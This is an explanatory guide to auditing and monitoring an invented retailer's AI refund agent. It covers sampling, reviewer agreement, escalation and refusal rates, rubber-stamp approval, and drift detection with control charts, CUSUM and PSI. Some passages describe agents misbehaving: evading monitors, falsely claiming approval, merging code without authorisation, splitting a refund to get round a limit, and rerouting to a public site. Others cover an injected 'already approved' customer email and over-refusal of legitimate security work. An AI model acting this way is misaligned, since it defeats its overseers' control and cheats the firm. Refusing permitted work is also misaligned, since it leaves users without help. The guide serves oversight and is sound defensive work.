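To measure what the AI reviewer misses, people have to read some of the payments it passed. Suppose that in a 30-day month it flags 1,200 of 52,200 payments and passes the other 51,000. The analyst reads all the flagged payments and finds that 360 are bad. The analyst also reads a random sample of 1,500 passed payments and finds that 15 are bad.

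| AI reviewer's verdict | Payments | Bad payments |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 360, counted |
| Passed | 51,000 | About 510, estimated from 15 in 1,500 |

The AI reviewer has therefore caught about 360 of 870 bad payments, or 41%. This rate could not have been estimated from the flagged cases alone. The estimate is rough because it depends on only 15 findings. The 95% confidence interval for the number of missed payments is about 290 to 840, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from 30% to 56%, which is still precise enough to reject a vendor's claim of 90%.

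The analyst should receive flagged and passed payments mixed together, without the AI's verdicts. Otherwise, the analyst may trust the AI and read the passed payments less carefully, which would make the AI look better than it is. Planted test cases can supplement this sample, but they test only for faults that someone thought to plant.

### Measuring whether reviewers agree

All these figures depend on the analyst's judgement being correct. The retailer can test that judgement by having two people read the same transcripts separately. Suppose the analyst and the deputy each read the same 100. The analyst finds faults in nine transcripts and the deputy in seven, including four that the analyst also faulted. They also agree that 88 are fine, so their overall agreement is 92%.

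That sounds good, but most refunds are fine, and two people who marked faults at random would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance that both would mark a fault at random is 0.09 × 0.07, and the chance that both would mark none is 0.91 × 0.93, which together come to about 0.853. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or about 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Between them, the two found faults in 12 transcripts but agreed on only four of those.

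The next step is to discuss the other eight. If the analyst and the deputy disagree about whether a small scratch counts as damage, the refund rule is vague and the agent is probably applying it inconsistently too. If one of them never opened the photographs, that person needs training. High agreement is reassuring but doesn't prove the reviewers are right, because a good forgery could fool both.

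The retailer can compare an AI reviewer with a person in the same way, or two AI reviewers with each other. The two grading methods in *Lie to Me* scored the same reasoning quite differently, so relying on a single automated grader is risky.

### What the reviewer writes down

For each transcript, the analyst answers the same six questions:

- Was the decision to pay or refuse correct under the rules in force?
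- Does the evidence show what those rules require?
- Did the right amount go to the right person?
- Did a rule, or a person with authority, allow the action?
- Did the agent use only the tools and contacts that the request needed?
- Does the agent's stated reason match the record?

The question about the reason comes last, so the analyst judges the action and evidence first. "Can't tell" is a useful answer because it often means the log lacks a field, and the analyst should report it like any other finding.

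A poor review record for 12 May might consist of one line:

> 12 May log reviewed, no issues.

The analyst could have written this after reading 100 transcripts or none. Here is an invented record of a proper review of the same day, in which the analyst comes across refund B:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reviewer and time | Refund quality analyst, 13 May, 9:10 a.m. to 12:40 p.m. |
| Completeness | 2,000 runs in the log; 2,000 requests in the customer request system |
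| Records read | 40 flagged payments, 50 random passed payments and 10 random refusals; list of run numbers attached |
| Finding | Run 48377: the agent paid $140 because the customer's email said the refunds team had approved the claim. The log contains no approval, and the photograph shows an undamaged lamp. The AI reviewer passed it. |
| Wider search | Three more payments in the past 30 days relied on an approval missing from the log, worth $415 in total |
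| Decision | From 3 p.m. on 13 May, the agent escalates any claim that mentions an earlier approval. Decided by the head of refunds. |
| Permanent fix | The lead developer makes the payment system reject any approval it can't find in the log. Due 20 May. |
| Closing check | The analyst reruns all four cases in the test system. Due 22 May. The finding stays open until they pass. |

The wider search matters because the analyst found this payment in a random sample. One bad payment in 50 suggests about 34 among the 1,700 that the AI reviewer passed that day, although the 95% range is 1 to about 180. Recovering $140 and closing the case would leave any others undetected. The search found only three more, but it looked for one trick, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of bad payment.

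A day without findings needs nearly as much detail. The analyst should still list the records, and could add that 50 clean payments are consistent with an error rate of up to about 6%. The head of refunds can use that figure to judge how much the review can support, although it is less reassuring than "no issues".

### Checking that the review took place

PCI DSS has a useful model for this check, although the requirement applies only to service providers, meaning firms that handle card data or affect its security on behalf of others. At least every three months, someone other than the usual reviewer must confirm that the daily log reviews are happening. The firm must document the results and what it did about any missed reviews, and the person responsible for compliance must sign off. According to the guidance, the check is not meant to repeat the reviews themselves.

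Each month, the invented retailer's auditor checks that a record exists for every day and then picks five days to examine. PCI DSS requires firms to log every access to their audit logs, which gives the auditor independent evidence. If the analyst's record lists 100 transcripts but the access log shows that the analyst opened only 12, or opened all 100 for four seconds each, the review didn't happen as described. The auditor also rereads ten transcripts without seeing the analyst's answers, which adds to the figures on agreement.

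The retailer needs to check that the AI reviewer is working. Since 31 March 2025, PCI DSS has required firms to detect and promptly address failures of their log review tools. If the AI reviewer crashes overnight, it flags nothing, which can look the same as a day without problems. The retailer's software should therefore count the transcripts the AI reviewer finished and alert the analyst if there are fewer than 2,000. If either reviewer misses a day, the analyst reviews that day afterwards and marks the record as late, with the real date of the review.

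## Counting escalations, refusals and overrides

The daily review covers 100 of the invented retailer's 2,000 requests. The retailer can notice changes among the rest by counting how often the agent escalates or refuses requests across the whole log. Where someone has checked the agent's decisions, the retailer can also count overrides, in which a human reverses or corrects a decision.

### What to divide by

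These are the three rates for an invented 30-day month:

| Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Requests the agent handed to a human | All requests received | 5,400 of 60,000 = 9% |
| Refusal | Requests the agent declined by itself | All requests received | 2,400 of 60,000 = 4% |
| Override | Decisions that a human reversed or corrected | Decisions of the same kind that a human examined | 15 of 1,500 randomly chosen payments = 1% |

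The override rate is the easiest to get wrong. In the same month, the analyst also reversed 360 of the 1,200 payments that the AI reviewer had flagged, or 30%. Dividing all 375 reversals by the month's 52,200 payments gives 0.7%, but that counts the AI reviewer as correct on 49,500 payments that nobody read.

An agent that escalates a case makes no decision, so staff who settle the case aren't overriding it. If the agent sends a recommendation with the case, the retailer should count separately how often staff depart from it. The log needs to include these staff decisions alongside the agent's actions, as *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) recommends.

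### Partial refusals, retries and unanswered escalations

Suppose a customer claims $150 for a lamp and its shade, and the agent pays $90 for the lamp only. Researchers don't agree on how to count such cases. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-level scale with a separate level for soft or partial refusals, while *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds direct and indirect refusals together. A retailer can decide more easily by comparing the amount claimed with the amount paid. If the agent decides to pay nothing, that is a refusal, regardless of how it words the email. If it pays part of the claim, that is a partial refusal, which the retailer should report on its own line.

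Sometimes the model supplier's safety filter blocks a reply before the agent can decide how to respond. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) logs these blocks separately from refusals. It also counts a refusal only when two AI judges from different model families agree, which gives a lower refusal rate than accepting either judge's verdict. A firm that changes its counting rule should recount some old cases under the new rule, or it may mistake the rule's effect for a change in the agent's behaviour.

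Retries can also distort the refusal rate. If the agent refuses a claim twice and pays it on the third attempt, the refusal rate is two in three per attempt but zero per claim. The rate per claim is better for measuring lost service, and the rate per attempt can show that customers are rewording claims until the agent pays. The main refusal rate should therefore count each claim once, by its latest outcome, with attempts reported separately.

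Repeated attempts in one conversation aren't independent either. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of refusals earlier in the conversation and then gave seven models legitimate tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate rose from 0% with no examples to 14.8% after 20, while Qwen3-30B-A3B's rose only to 0.8%. The retailer should therefore use a new conversation when it reruns a refused claim to check the decision.

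An escalation counts even if nobody answers it. Suppose staff have 24 hours to respond, and they answer 150 of the day's 180 escalations in time. The escalation rate is still 9%, and the on-time response rate is 83%. The response rate should include only escalations whose 24 hours are up, since staff may still answer newer ones in time. If the software lets the agent decide after 24 hours without a reply, the log should record that decision as the agent's own. Otherwise, 30 cases a day would appear to have had human oversight when they had none.

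### Escalations that never happened

The escalation rate does not measure how many cases the agent settled itself but should have escalated. The only way to estimate that number is to read a sample of completed cases.

If six of the 15 bad payments in the analyst's random sample were claims that the rules required the agent to escalate, the agent missed an estimated 204 escalations among the 51,000 payments that the AI reviewer passed. If the flagged payments include another 96, the total is about 300, with a 95% range of roughly 170 to 540. If all 5,400 actual escalations were necessary, the agent escalated about 95% of the claims it should have. This excludes any missed escalations among the refusals, which need their own sample.

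Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives real examples of what such reading can find. The research group studied 8,600 of people's sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of agents evading a monitor in about 2% of them, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in another roughly 2%. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Runs like these look the same in a count of escalations as runs that needed no approval.

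### What a rise or fall can mean

None of the three rates has a direction that is always good:

| Change | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More refusals | The agent is catching more invalid claims | It is turning away honest customers, or someone is attacking it with forged claims | Refused claims, and how many accounts sent them |
| Fewer refusals | Customers understand the rules better | Customers have learned what to write to get paid | Paid claims that the agent had refused earlier |
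| More escalations | Claims have become harder | The agent is passing on cases it should settle | Escalated cases that staff thought unnecessary |
| Fewer escalations | The agent's judgement has improved | It is exceeding its authority | A sample of completed payments |
| More overrides | Reviewers have become more careful | The agent's decisions have become worse | Old cases, given to the same reviewers again |
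| Fewer overrides | The agent's decisions have improved | Reviewers are approving everything | Planted mistakes, and the time spent on each case |

The same refusal rate can result from an attack or from legitimate customers being turned away, and the two need opposite responses. If refusals rise from 80 to 140 a day and most of the extra 60 come from four new accounts, the agent may be correctly refusing an attack. If they come from 60 long-standing customers with broken lamps, the retailer may have made its rules too strict or switched to a more cautious model.

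### When the mix of requests changes

A total can also move when the agent has not changed at all. Suppose the agent escalates 5% of simple requests and 25% of complex ones. The total depends on how many of each it receives:

> total escalation rate = (simple share × 5%) + (complex share × 25%)

With 80% simple requests, the total is 9%. If simple requests rise to 90%, it falls to 7%, although the agent treats each type exactly as before. The reverse can happen too, as in the last row here:

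| Day | Simple requests | Complex requests | Total escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual mix | 80 of 1,600 (5%) | 100 of 400 (25%) | 180 of 2,000 (9%) |
| More simple requests | 90 of 1,800 (5%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 140 of 2,000 (7%) |
| More complex requests, and less caution | 70 of 1,400 (5%) | 110 of 600 (18.3%) | 180 of 2,000 (9%) |

On the last day, the agent kept many more complex cases to itself, but the dashboard would show the usual 9%.

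Under its original control, the retailer would lower the agent's limit if the agent escalated fewer than 6% of requests. If simple requests rose above 95% of the total, the rate would drop below 6% and the retailer would lower the limit even though the agent's behaviour had not changed. The retailer therefore has to calculate a separate rate for each type of request. If managers also want a single figure, they can apply each day's rates to the usual mix of requests. For the last row, that gives 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 18.3%, or about 7.7%, which shows the fall.

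The request form or another system should assign each request's type before the agent starts work. An agent that classified its own requests could move a difficult claim into the simple group and distort both groups' rates. Using too many types makes the groups small, and the rates of small groups vary a lot by chance. With 200 complex requests a day and a true rate of 25%, the measured daily rate will commonly fall anywhere between 19% and 31%, so a firm also needs statistical tests for drift.

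Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long its coding agent, Claude Code, worked before stopping. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then declined somewhat. The decline may reflect a change in the mix of sessions, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have brought different projects. Anthropic thinks a combination of causes is most likely, but hasn't separated them.

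### Unwarranted refusals in a cyber defence competition

A study of security work shows how much an overall refusal rate can hide. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt came from legitimate defensive work, so the group could treat every refusal as unwarranted. The three models refused 291 prompts, or 12.2%, but the rate varied widely by task:

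| Task | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making systems harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| Analysing logs | 0% |

A firm that used these models mainly to read logs could report almost no refusals while its staff got little help securing a server. The models' overall refusal rates also differed, at 6.6%, 10.2% and 19.5%.

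The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, compared with 11.6% of the others. The two groups may have contained different tasks, but when Campbell and colleagues removed the claims of authorisation from the same tasks, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is a reason to test whether a sentence such as "you are authorised to issue refunds" makes an agent more cautious, although the study examined single prompts, not agents.

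All three percentages date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models. The group also used software that searched for typical phrases, and counted outright refusals, refusals with an explanation and vague answers together. A stricter definition of refusal would have given lower rates.

The retailer has a harder task than these researchers because some of its refused claims are invalid. To estimate how many refusals were unwarranted, someone has to check a random sample of them against the evidence. Counting complaints would give a biased estimate, since some customers give up without complaining.

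### How often people interrupt and agents ask

Two studies of Claude Code disagree about whether the user or the agent is more likely to stop the work. In Anthropic's study, users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. Experienced users also let the agent run without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for newer users. A firm that counted only approvals might conclude that experienced users had stopped supervising, but they may have switched to watching the agent and interrupting it.

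Anthropic also found that, across 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These results illustrate why escalation rates need to be split by type. Anthropic acknowledges that they don't establish that the agent asked at the right moments.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who work on public projects and had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted in about 4.5% of turns and the agent asked for clarification in about 3%, the opposite order from the other study. These developers may differ from other Claude Code users, and the two studies may have counted questions differently.

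The definition of an override affects the measured rate even more. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back after the agent had finished in about 46% of turns, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. The rate of human disagreement with the same agent was therefore 4.5% if disagreement meant stopping the agent, and about 46% if it meant objecting afterwards.

Not all interruptions are disagreements either. In Anthropic's sample, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) counts a message that follows the agent's work as pushback if the person says the agent got something wrong or changes course because of what it did. Answering the agent's question doesn't count, and neither does adding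 information the agent could not have had. By this rule, the retailer should not count an override when a supervisor corrects a refund because the customer has since returned the lamp.

### People who approve almost everything

A low number of overrides is reassuring only if the reviewers would have noticed a bad decision. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they look critically at some decisions.

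To test reviewers directly, Anthropic had a research firm give coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it in 143 sessions (13.6%). They caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used this result to justify a change to its own product. The testers were also not protecting their own projects, so developers at work might do better. Still, a result this low is strong evidence that reviewers can approve most requests while checking very little.

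People did better in a smaller experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task.

| How the agent got permission | Out-of-scope requests that people approved |
|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 96 of 238 (40.3%) |
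| A model allowed some actions and referred the rest | 142 of 308 (46.1%) |
| The person set rules in advance and decided whenever a rule was "ask" | 133 of 199 (66.8%) |

The last group saw only the requests that their own rules sent back to them, so its percentage isn't strictly comparable. Among people who decided on every action, approval ranged from 21% for a public post about the user's travels to 88% for a phone call to the airport. They stopped about 60% of out-of-scope actions, while people in Anthropic's test stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. The difference may be because bad requests were more common in Yan's study (seven of 18) than in Anthropic's (one per session), and people may stop looking for something they rarely see. A refund supervisor's mix of requests is closer to the one in Anthropic's test.

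Reviewers don't always become more compliant, though. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on decision aids in courts, cites evidence that automated recommendations lost influence over time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that people's tendency to rely too much on automated output appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

A retailer therefore has to measure its own staff. If the agent sends recommendations with its escalated cases, the retailer can add 20 deliberately wrong ones a month, with payments disabled for those cases. A low override rate is reassuring if staff catch 18 of them, but not if they catch three. Logs showing that staff approved cases without opening the photograph are another warning sign. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI tools that help people find homes, treats high acceptance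 combined with little attention to explanations as the best sign of unchecked approval. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists remedies including having people judge a case before they see the recommendation, requiring a written reason for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements.

### Trying another route after a denial

Even rates split by type count each event on its own, so they miss warning signs that depend on the order of events. One is the red flag that Chetan Arora described to The Indian Express after the Medicare incident: an agent is denied access and then tries another way. The invented retailer's split refund could start like this:

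| Step | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Pay $340 for order 90311 | Denied: above the agent's limit |
| 8 | Pay $170 for order 90311 | Accepted |
| 9 | Pay $170 for order 90311 | Accepted |

The day's figures would include one more denied payment and two more successful ones. The run would count as neither a refusal nor an escalation, and it would add an override only if someone happened to read it. To find it, software has to look for a denial followed by another attempt to reach the same result, with no new approval in between:

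> rerouting rate = runs with such an attempt ÷ runs with at least one denial

The new route might be a different tool, another login or a smaller amount. The software should link attempts by order, customer or file, and search across runs as well as within them. Arora also warns about slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic, and about agents whose coordination is visible only at the group level. A search limited to single runs would miss an agent that tries the same locked file once a day or passes the job to a second agent.

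Most second attempts are harmless. Gusto, a payroll company, says Claude Code's automated check blocked at least one action in about 10% of its sessions. According to Anthropic, Claude usually responds to a block by finding a safer way or asking the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, which limits an agent that keeps trying. This rule would miss the split refund, because the agent found a way round the refund limit after only one denial.

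A change of route is therefore a better guide than the number of attempts. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the automated check blocked it. No permission denial appears in the account of this case, so a search limited to denials might have missed it. The retailer could send a run to a reviewer whenever the agent follows a failed step with one that uses a different login, contacts someone new or divides a payment. Repeating the same call after a timeout would not trigger a review.

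The reviewer also needs a rule to compare the new route with. Arora points out that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". If the retailer hasn't specified whether the $200 limit applies to each payment or to the whole order, the search will find the two $170 payments, but the reviewer won't be able to say whether the agent exceeded its authority.

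## Detecting drift from a baseline

The invented refund agent normally refuses about 80 of its 2,000 daily requests, or 4%. If it refuses 90 one day, the increase could be chance or the start of drift, a lasting change in an agent's inputs or behaviour relative to its baseline. The baseline can be an earlier period or a set of test cases. The retailer has to work out whether the increase is drift and, if so, what caused it.

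### Four causes and a fixed test set

A change in one of the retailer's rates usually has one of four causes. Customers may be sending different requests, the supplier may have changed the model, or the retailer may have changed the agent's instructions or tools. The grader, meaning the person or AI model that judges the agent's decisions, may also have changed. If the supplier updates the AI reviewer, the reviewer might flag 70 payments a day instead of 40 even though the agent behaves as before. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) also lists changes in the documents a system retrieves and in the feedback it gets from users.

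A fixed test set helps to tell these apart. Every day, the agent decides the same stored requests again in the retailer's test system, so a change in customers can't explain a change in the results.

| Cause | Live traffic | Fixed test set | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | Rates change | Nothing changes | Compare the rates for each type of request |
| Different model | Rates change | Decisions change | Rerun the set on the old model version |
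| Different instructions or tools | Rates change | Decisions change | Restore the old instructions or tools one at a time |
| Different grader | Scores change, but payments and refusals don't | Scores change, but decisions don't | Have the grader score old transcripts again |

The retailer still has to watch live traffic, because a test set covers only the kinds of request someone thought to include. It would not contain a new type of forged receipt.

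To freeze a test set, the retailer has to fix the date and save the order records and photographs along with the customers' messages. If the retailer accepts claims within 30 days of purchase and the test system uses today's date, every stored claim will eventually be too late and the agent will correctly refuse it. The retailer should leave the instructions and tools unfrozen so that the test shows the effect of changing them.

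The choice of cases also affects how soon drift shows up. In a set of 500 requests with the usual mix, the agent would refuse about 20, and a rise in the refusal rate from 4% to 4.5% would add only two or three. A set with many borderline claims will show drift sooner, because a small change in the agent's caution alters those decisions, but it can't be used to measure the live refusal rate.

Before relying on the set, the retailer should run it several times with nothing changed, to see how much the decisions vary by chance. If the unchanged agent departs from its baseline decision in about 12 of 400 cases each day, a day with 30 departures would deserve attention. Counting departures works better than comparing refusal rates, because 15 new refusals and 15 new payments would leave the refusal rate unchanged.

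### The 2023 study of ChatGPT and its critics

The best-known study of drift in language models shows how much depends on the choice of test questions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then used in ChatGPT. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, close to chance, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions, so a firm using it would have seen refusals rise without any change in its customers' behavior.

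The first version of the paper reported a larger fall, from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. But *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that every number in that test was prime. In the essay's own test of 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Neither version usually carried out the calculation. The essay concludes that the models' behaviour had changed, but that there was no evidence of lost ability.

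The revised test was half composite numbers and still showed a large fall in accuracy. This is probably compatible with the critics' result, because they left out composite numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range in which more than half of the composite numbers are even. The March version could recognise those easy cases, but the June version called nearly everything composite.

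The essay also objected to the coding test. Chen and colleagues counted a reply as a success only if the whole reply ran as a program, and they didn't check whether the code was correct. The June version of GPT-4 added text around its code, so more of its replies failed under the same rule, which measured formatting more than skill.

The critics' distinction between behaviour and ability offers limited reassurance to a firm that depends on a model because, as they accept, a change in behaviour can break a working product even if the ability is still there. Their complaint about the prime numbers also applies to the refund agent. If its test set contained only valid claims, an agent that had started paying every claim would get a perfect score. The set also needs claims the agent should refuse and claims it should escalate.

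One useful sign of drift in the study was answer length, which can be measured without a grader. Although Chen and colleagues had asked the models to reason step by step, GPT-4's average answer to the prime number questions shrank from 638 characters in March to about four in June. The retailer could similarly track how much its agent writes and how many steps it takes.

*ChatLog* (2023) describes putting the same questions to ChatGPT every day and every month. Chen and colleagues say it found mostly small shifts, below 5%. Their own study compared two versions with known dates, but a supplier can also change the model behind an unchanged name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had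 reversed. It also notes that a single version in the 2023 study contradicted itself in 2.8% or 7.0% of repeated answers, so some disagreement is normal. The retailer should ask its supplier for a dated version, if one exists, and keep running the test set either way.

### A control chart for refusals

For live traffic, the retailer needs to know how much the refusal rate varies by chance. Suppose each request has the same probability p of ending in a refusal, whatever happens to the others. Score a refusal as 1 and anything else as 0. The average score is then p, and its variance, which measures spread, is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent requests divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the day's rate and p:

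> standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.04 × 0.96/2,000) ≈ 0.44 percentage points

A control chart plots each day's rate against limits on either side of the baseline. *Constructing Charts for Proportion Nonconforming (p Charts)*, a software manual, gives three standard errors as the default:

> limits = 4% ± 3 × 0.438 percentage points ≈ 2.7% and 5.3%

The retailer would therefore investigate a day with 107 or more refusals, or with 53 or fewer.

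If nothing has changed, about 0.27% of days will fall outside these limits, which SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* converts to one false alarm every 370 days on average. Limits wide enough to keep false alarms this rare are slow to detect small changes. If the true refusal rate rises to 4.5%, the daily standard error is about 0.46 points and the upper limit is still 1.76 standard errors above that rate. About 4% of days will cross the limit, so the first crossing takes about 25 days on average, by which time the agent has refused roughly 250 more requests than usual. A jump to 6% would cross the limit on the first day about 90% of the time.

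These figures depend on requests and days being independent. They probably aren't, because a faulty batch of lamps can produce similar claims for a week, and Mondays may differ from Saturdays. If such effects raise the normal daily variation from 0.44 to 0.6 points, the same limits will give a false alarm about every 35 days. The retailer should compare the formula's result with the variation it saw during the baseline period and use wider limits if the observed variation is larger. It can also compare each Monday with earlier Mondays.

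Separate charts for each type of request show changes that aren't visible in the total. On the earlier invented day when the agent escalated 110 of 600 complex requests, the overall escalation rate stayed at 9%. A chart for complex requests, with a baseline of 25%, would have had a lower limit of 19.7% for that many requests, and the day's rate of 18.3% was below it. Using more charts also produces more false alarms. With 20 charts, the retailer should expect a false alarm about every 18 days.

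### Adding up small deviations

A control chart judges each day alone, so ten slightly high days in a row can pass without an alarm. The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, adds those days together. With an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, both in standard errors, it works like this for a rise in refusals:

1. Subtract the usual 80 refusals from the day's number and divide by 8.76, which is the standard error expressed in refusals. Call the result z.
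2. Subtract the allowance of 0.5, so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate.
3. Add what is left to the previous day's total. If the new total is below zero, set it to zero.
4. Investigate when the total passes 5.

*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from an online textbook, writes this as a pair of sums, one for rises and one for falls:

> C⁺ today = max(0, C⁺ yesterday + z − 0.5)
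>
> C⁻ today = max(0, C⁻ yesterday − z − 0.5)

Here is an invented run of days after the true rate has risen to about 4.5%. The total for rises starts at zero:

| Day | Refusals | z | Total for rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 1.37 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 85 | 0.57 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 97 | 1.94 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 88 | 0.91 | 2.79 |
| 5 | 78 | −0.23 | 2.06 |
| 6 | 99 | 2.17 | 3.73 |
| 7 | 90 | 1.14 | 4.37 |
| 8 | 96 | 1.83 | 5.70 |

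No day came near 107 refusals, so the control chart would not have flagged the change. The total passes 5 on day 8. It was last at zero just before day 1, which gives a rough date for the change. The retailer can start by looking for anything it or its supplier altered around then.

Eight days is also close to the average. A standard approximation for the number of days until one of these sums passes its limit is:

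> average days ≈ (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1)/(2Δ²)

Here Δ is the size of the change minus the allowance, and b is the limit plus 1.166. A rise of half a percentage point is 1.14 standard errors, so Δ is 0.64 and b is 6.166, which gives about 8 days. If nothing has changed, Δ is −0.5 and the formula gives about 940 days for each sum, or one false alarm about every 470 days with both sums running. So in this example the method is three times as fast as the control chart and has slightly fewer false alarms. These figures are averages. SigmaXL found in simulations that the actual intervals vary widely, so a false alarm in the first month doesn't mean the calculation was wrong.

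Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best allowance is half the shift the retailer wants to detect, so the common default of 0.5 suits a shift of one standard error. A smaller allowance suits smaller shifts but reacts more slowly to large ones. The retailer can also keep the control chart to catch sudden large changes. Running both would produce about one false alarm every seven months.

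CUSUM also assumes that days are independent, and it is sensitive to repeated small errors. If the normal variation were really 0.6 points, it would give a false alarm about every 55 days. Several correlated high days would make false alarms more likely, because CUSUM adds them up as if each were new evidence.

### The population stability index

Both methods follow a single rate. To check whether the mix of requests has changed, many firms use the population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring. For each category, it multiplies the change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio between the new share and the old one, then adds up the results:

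> PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose simple requests rise from 80% to 90% of the invented retailer's total:

> simple: (0.90 − 0.80) × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.80) ≈ 0.012
>
> complex: (0.10 − 0.20) × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.20) ≈ 0.069
>
> PSI ≈ 0.08

By convention, a value below 0.1 needs no action, one between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the firm has to rebuild its model. A value of 0.08 would therefore need no action, even though complex requests have halved from 400 a day to 200.

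The bands have little statistical basis. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces them to a 1994 book on credit scoring, which did not tie them to a particular size of shift or to the sample size. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) found that people used them without regard to how often they raise false alarms or miss real changes.

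Chance produces much larger PSI values in small samples than in large ones. If the mix hasn't changed, the sample size n × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution, a standard curve for judging differences between counts. With 2,000 requests and two categories, chance alone would produce a PSI above 0.0019 on only one day in 20. The retailer's 0.08 is about 42 times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. With small samples, the bands can instead raise false alarms. In Potgieter and colleagues' simulations of 50 records in ten categories, PSI reached 0.25 about 24% of the time even though nothing had changed.

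They also report that with 500 records, a true index of 0.1 almost never led to a reading of 0.25. This is weaker evidence against the bands than they suggest, because a value of 0.1 is only supposed to prompt an investigation. The main problem with the bands is that nobody can say what 0.1 means for a particular business.

Their alternative sets the largest acceptable change in any category's share, such as five percentage points, and tests whether the data show a larger one. This suits the retailer better because its staff can discuss whether five points is too many, and the fall from 20% to 10% would clearly exceed that limit. It also avoids the opposite mistake of flagging changes too small to matter. With 2,000 requests a day, an ordinary significance test would flag a shift of less than two points.

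### Renewing a baseline without absorbing the drift

All these methods depend on the baseline. NCSS's *P Charts*, another software manual, estimates the usual rate from an initial series of samples. Five days would be too few for the refund agent. The estimate would typically be off by about 0.2 points, and if it were too low by that much, about two in three normal days would be above it. The sum for rises would then give a false alarm about every seven weeks. Thirty days reduces the typical error to 0.08 points and covers four full weeks. Someone should also read a sample of decisions from that period, because an agent can be consistently wrong.

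A baseline eventually goes out of date, so one remedy is to compare each day with the 30 days before it. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that exchanged answers to 50 questions. The answers to ten of the questions changed over time. Control limits set from a fixed early period triggered repeated alarms as the agents learned the new answers. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 rounds mostly avoided these alarms.

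The researchers then made one agent begin giving false answers. The moving limits easily detected the change when it happened over 10 rounds. When it was spread over 800 rounds, the limits moved along with it and mostly missed it, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and stayed down.

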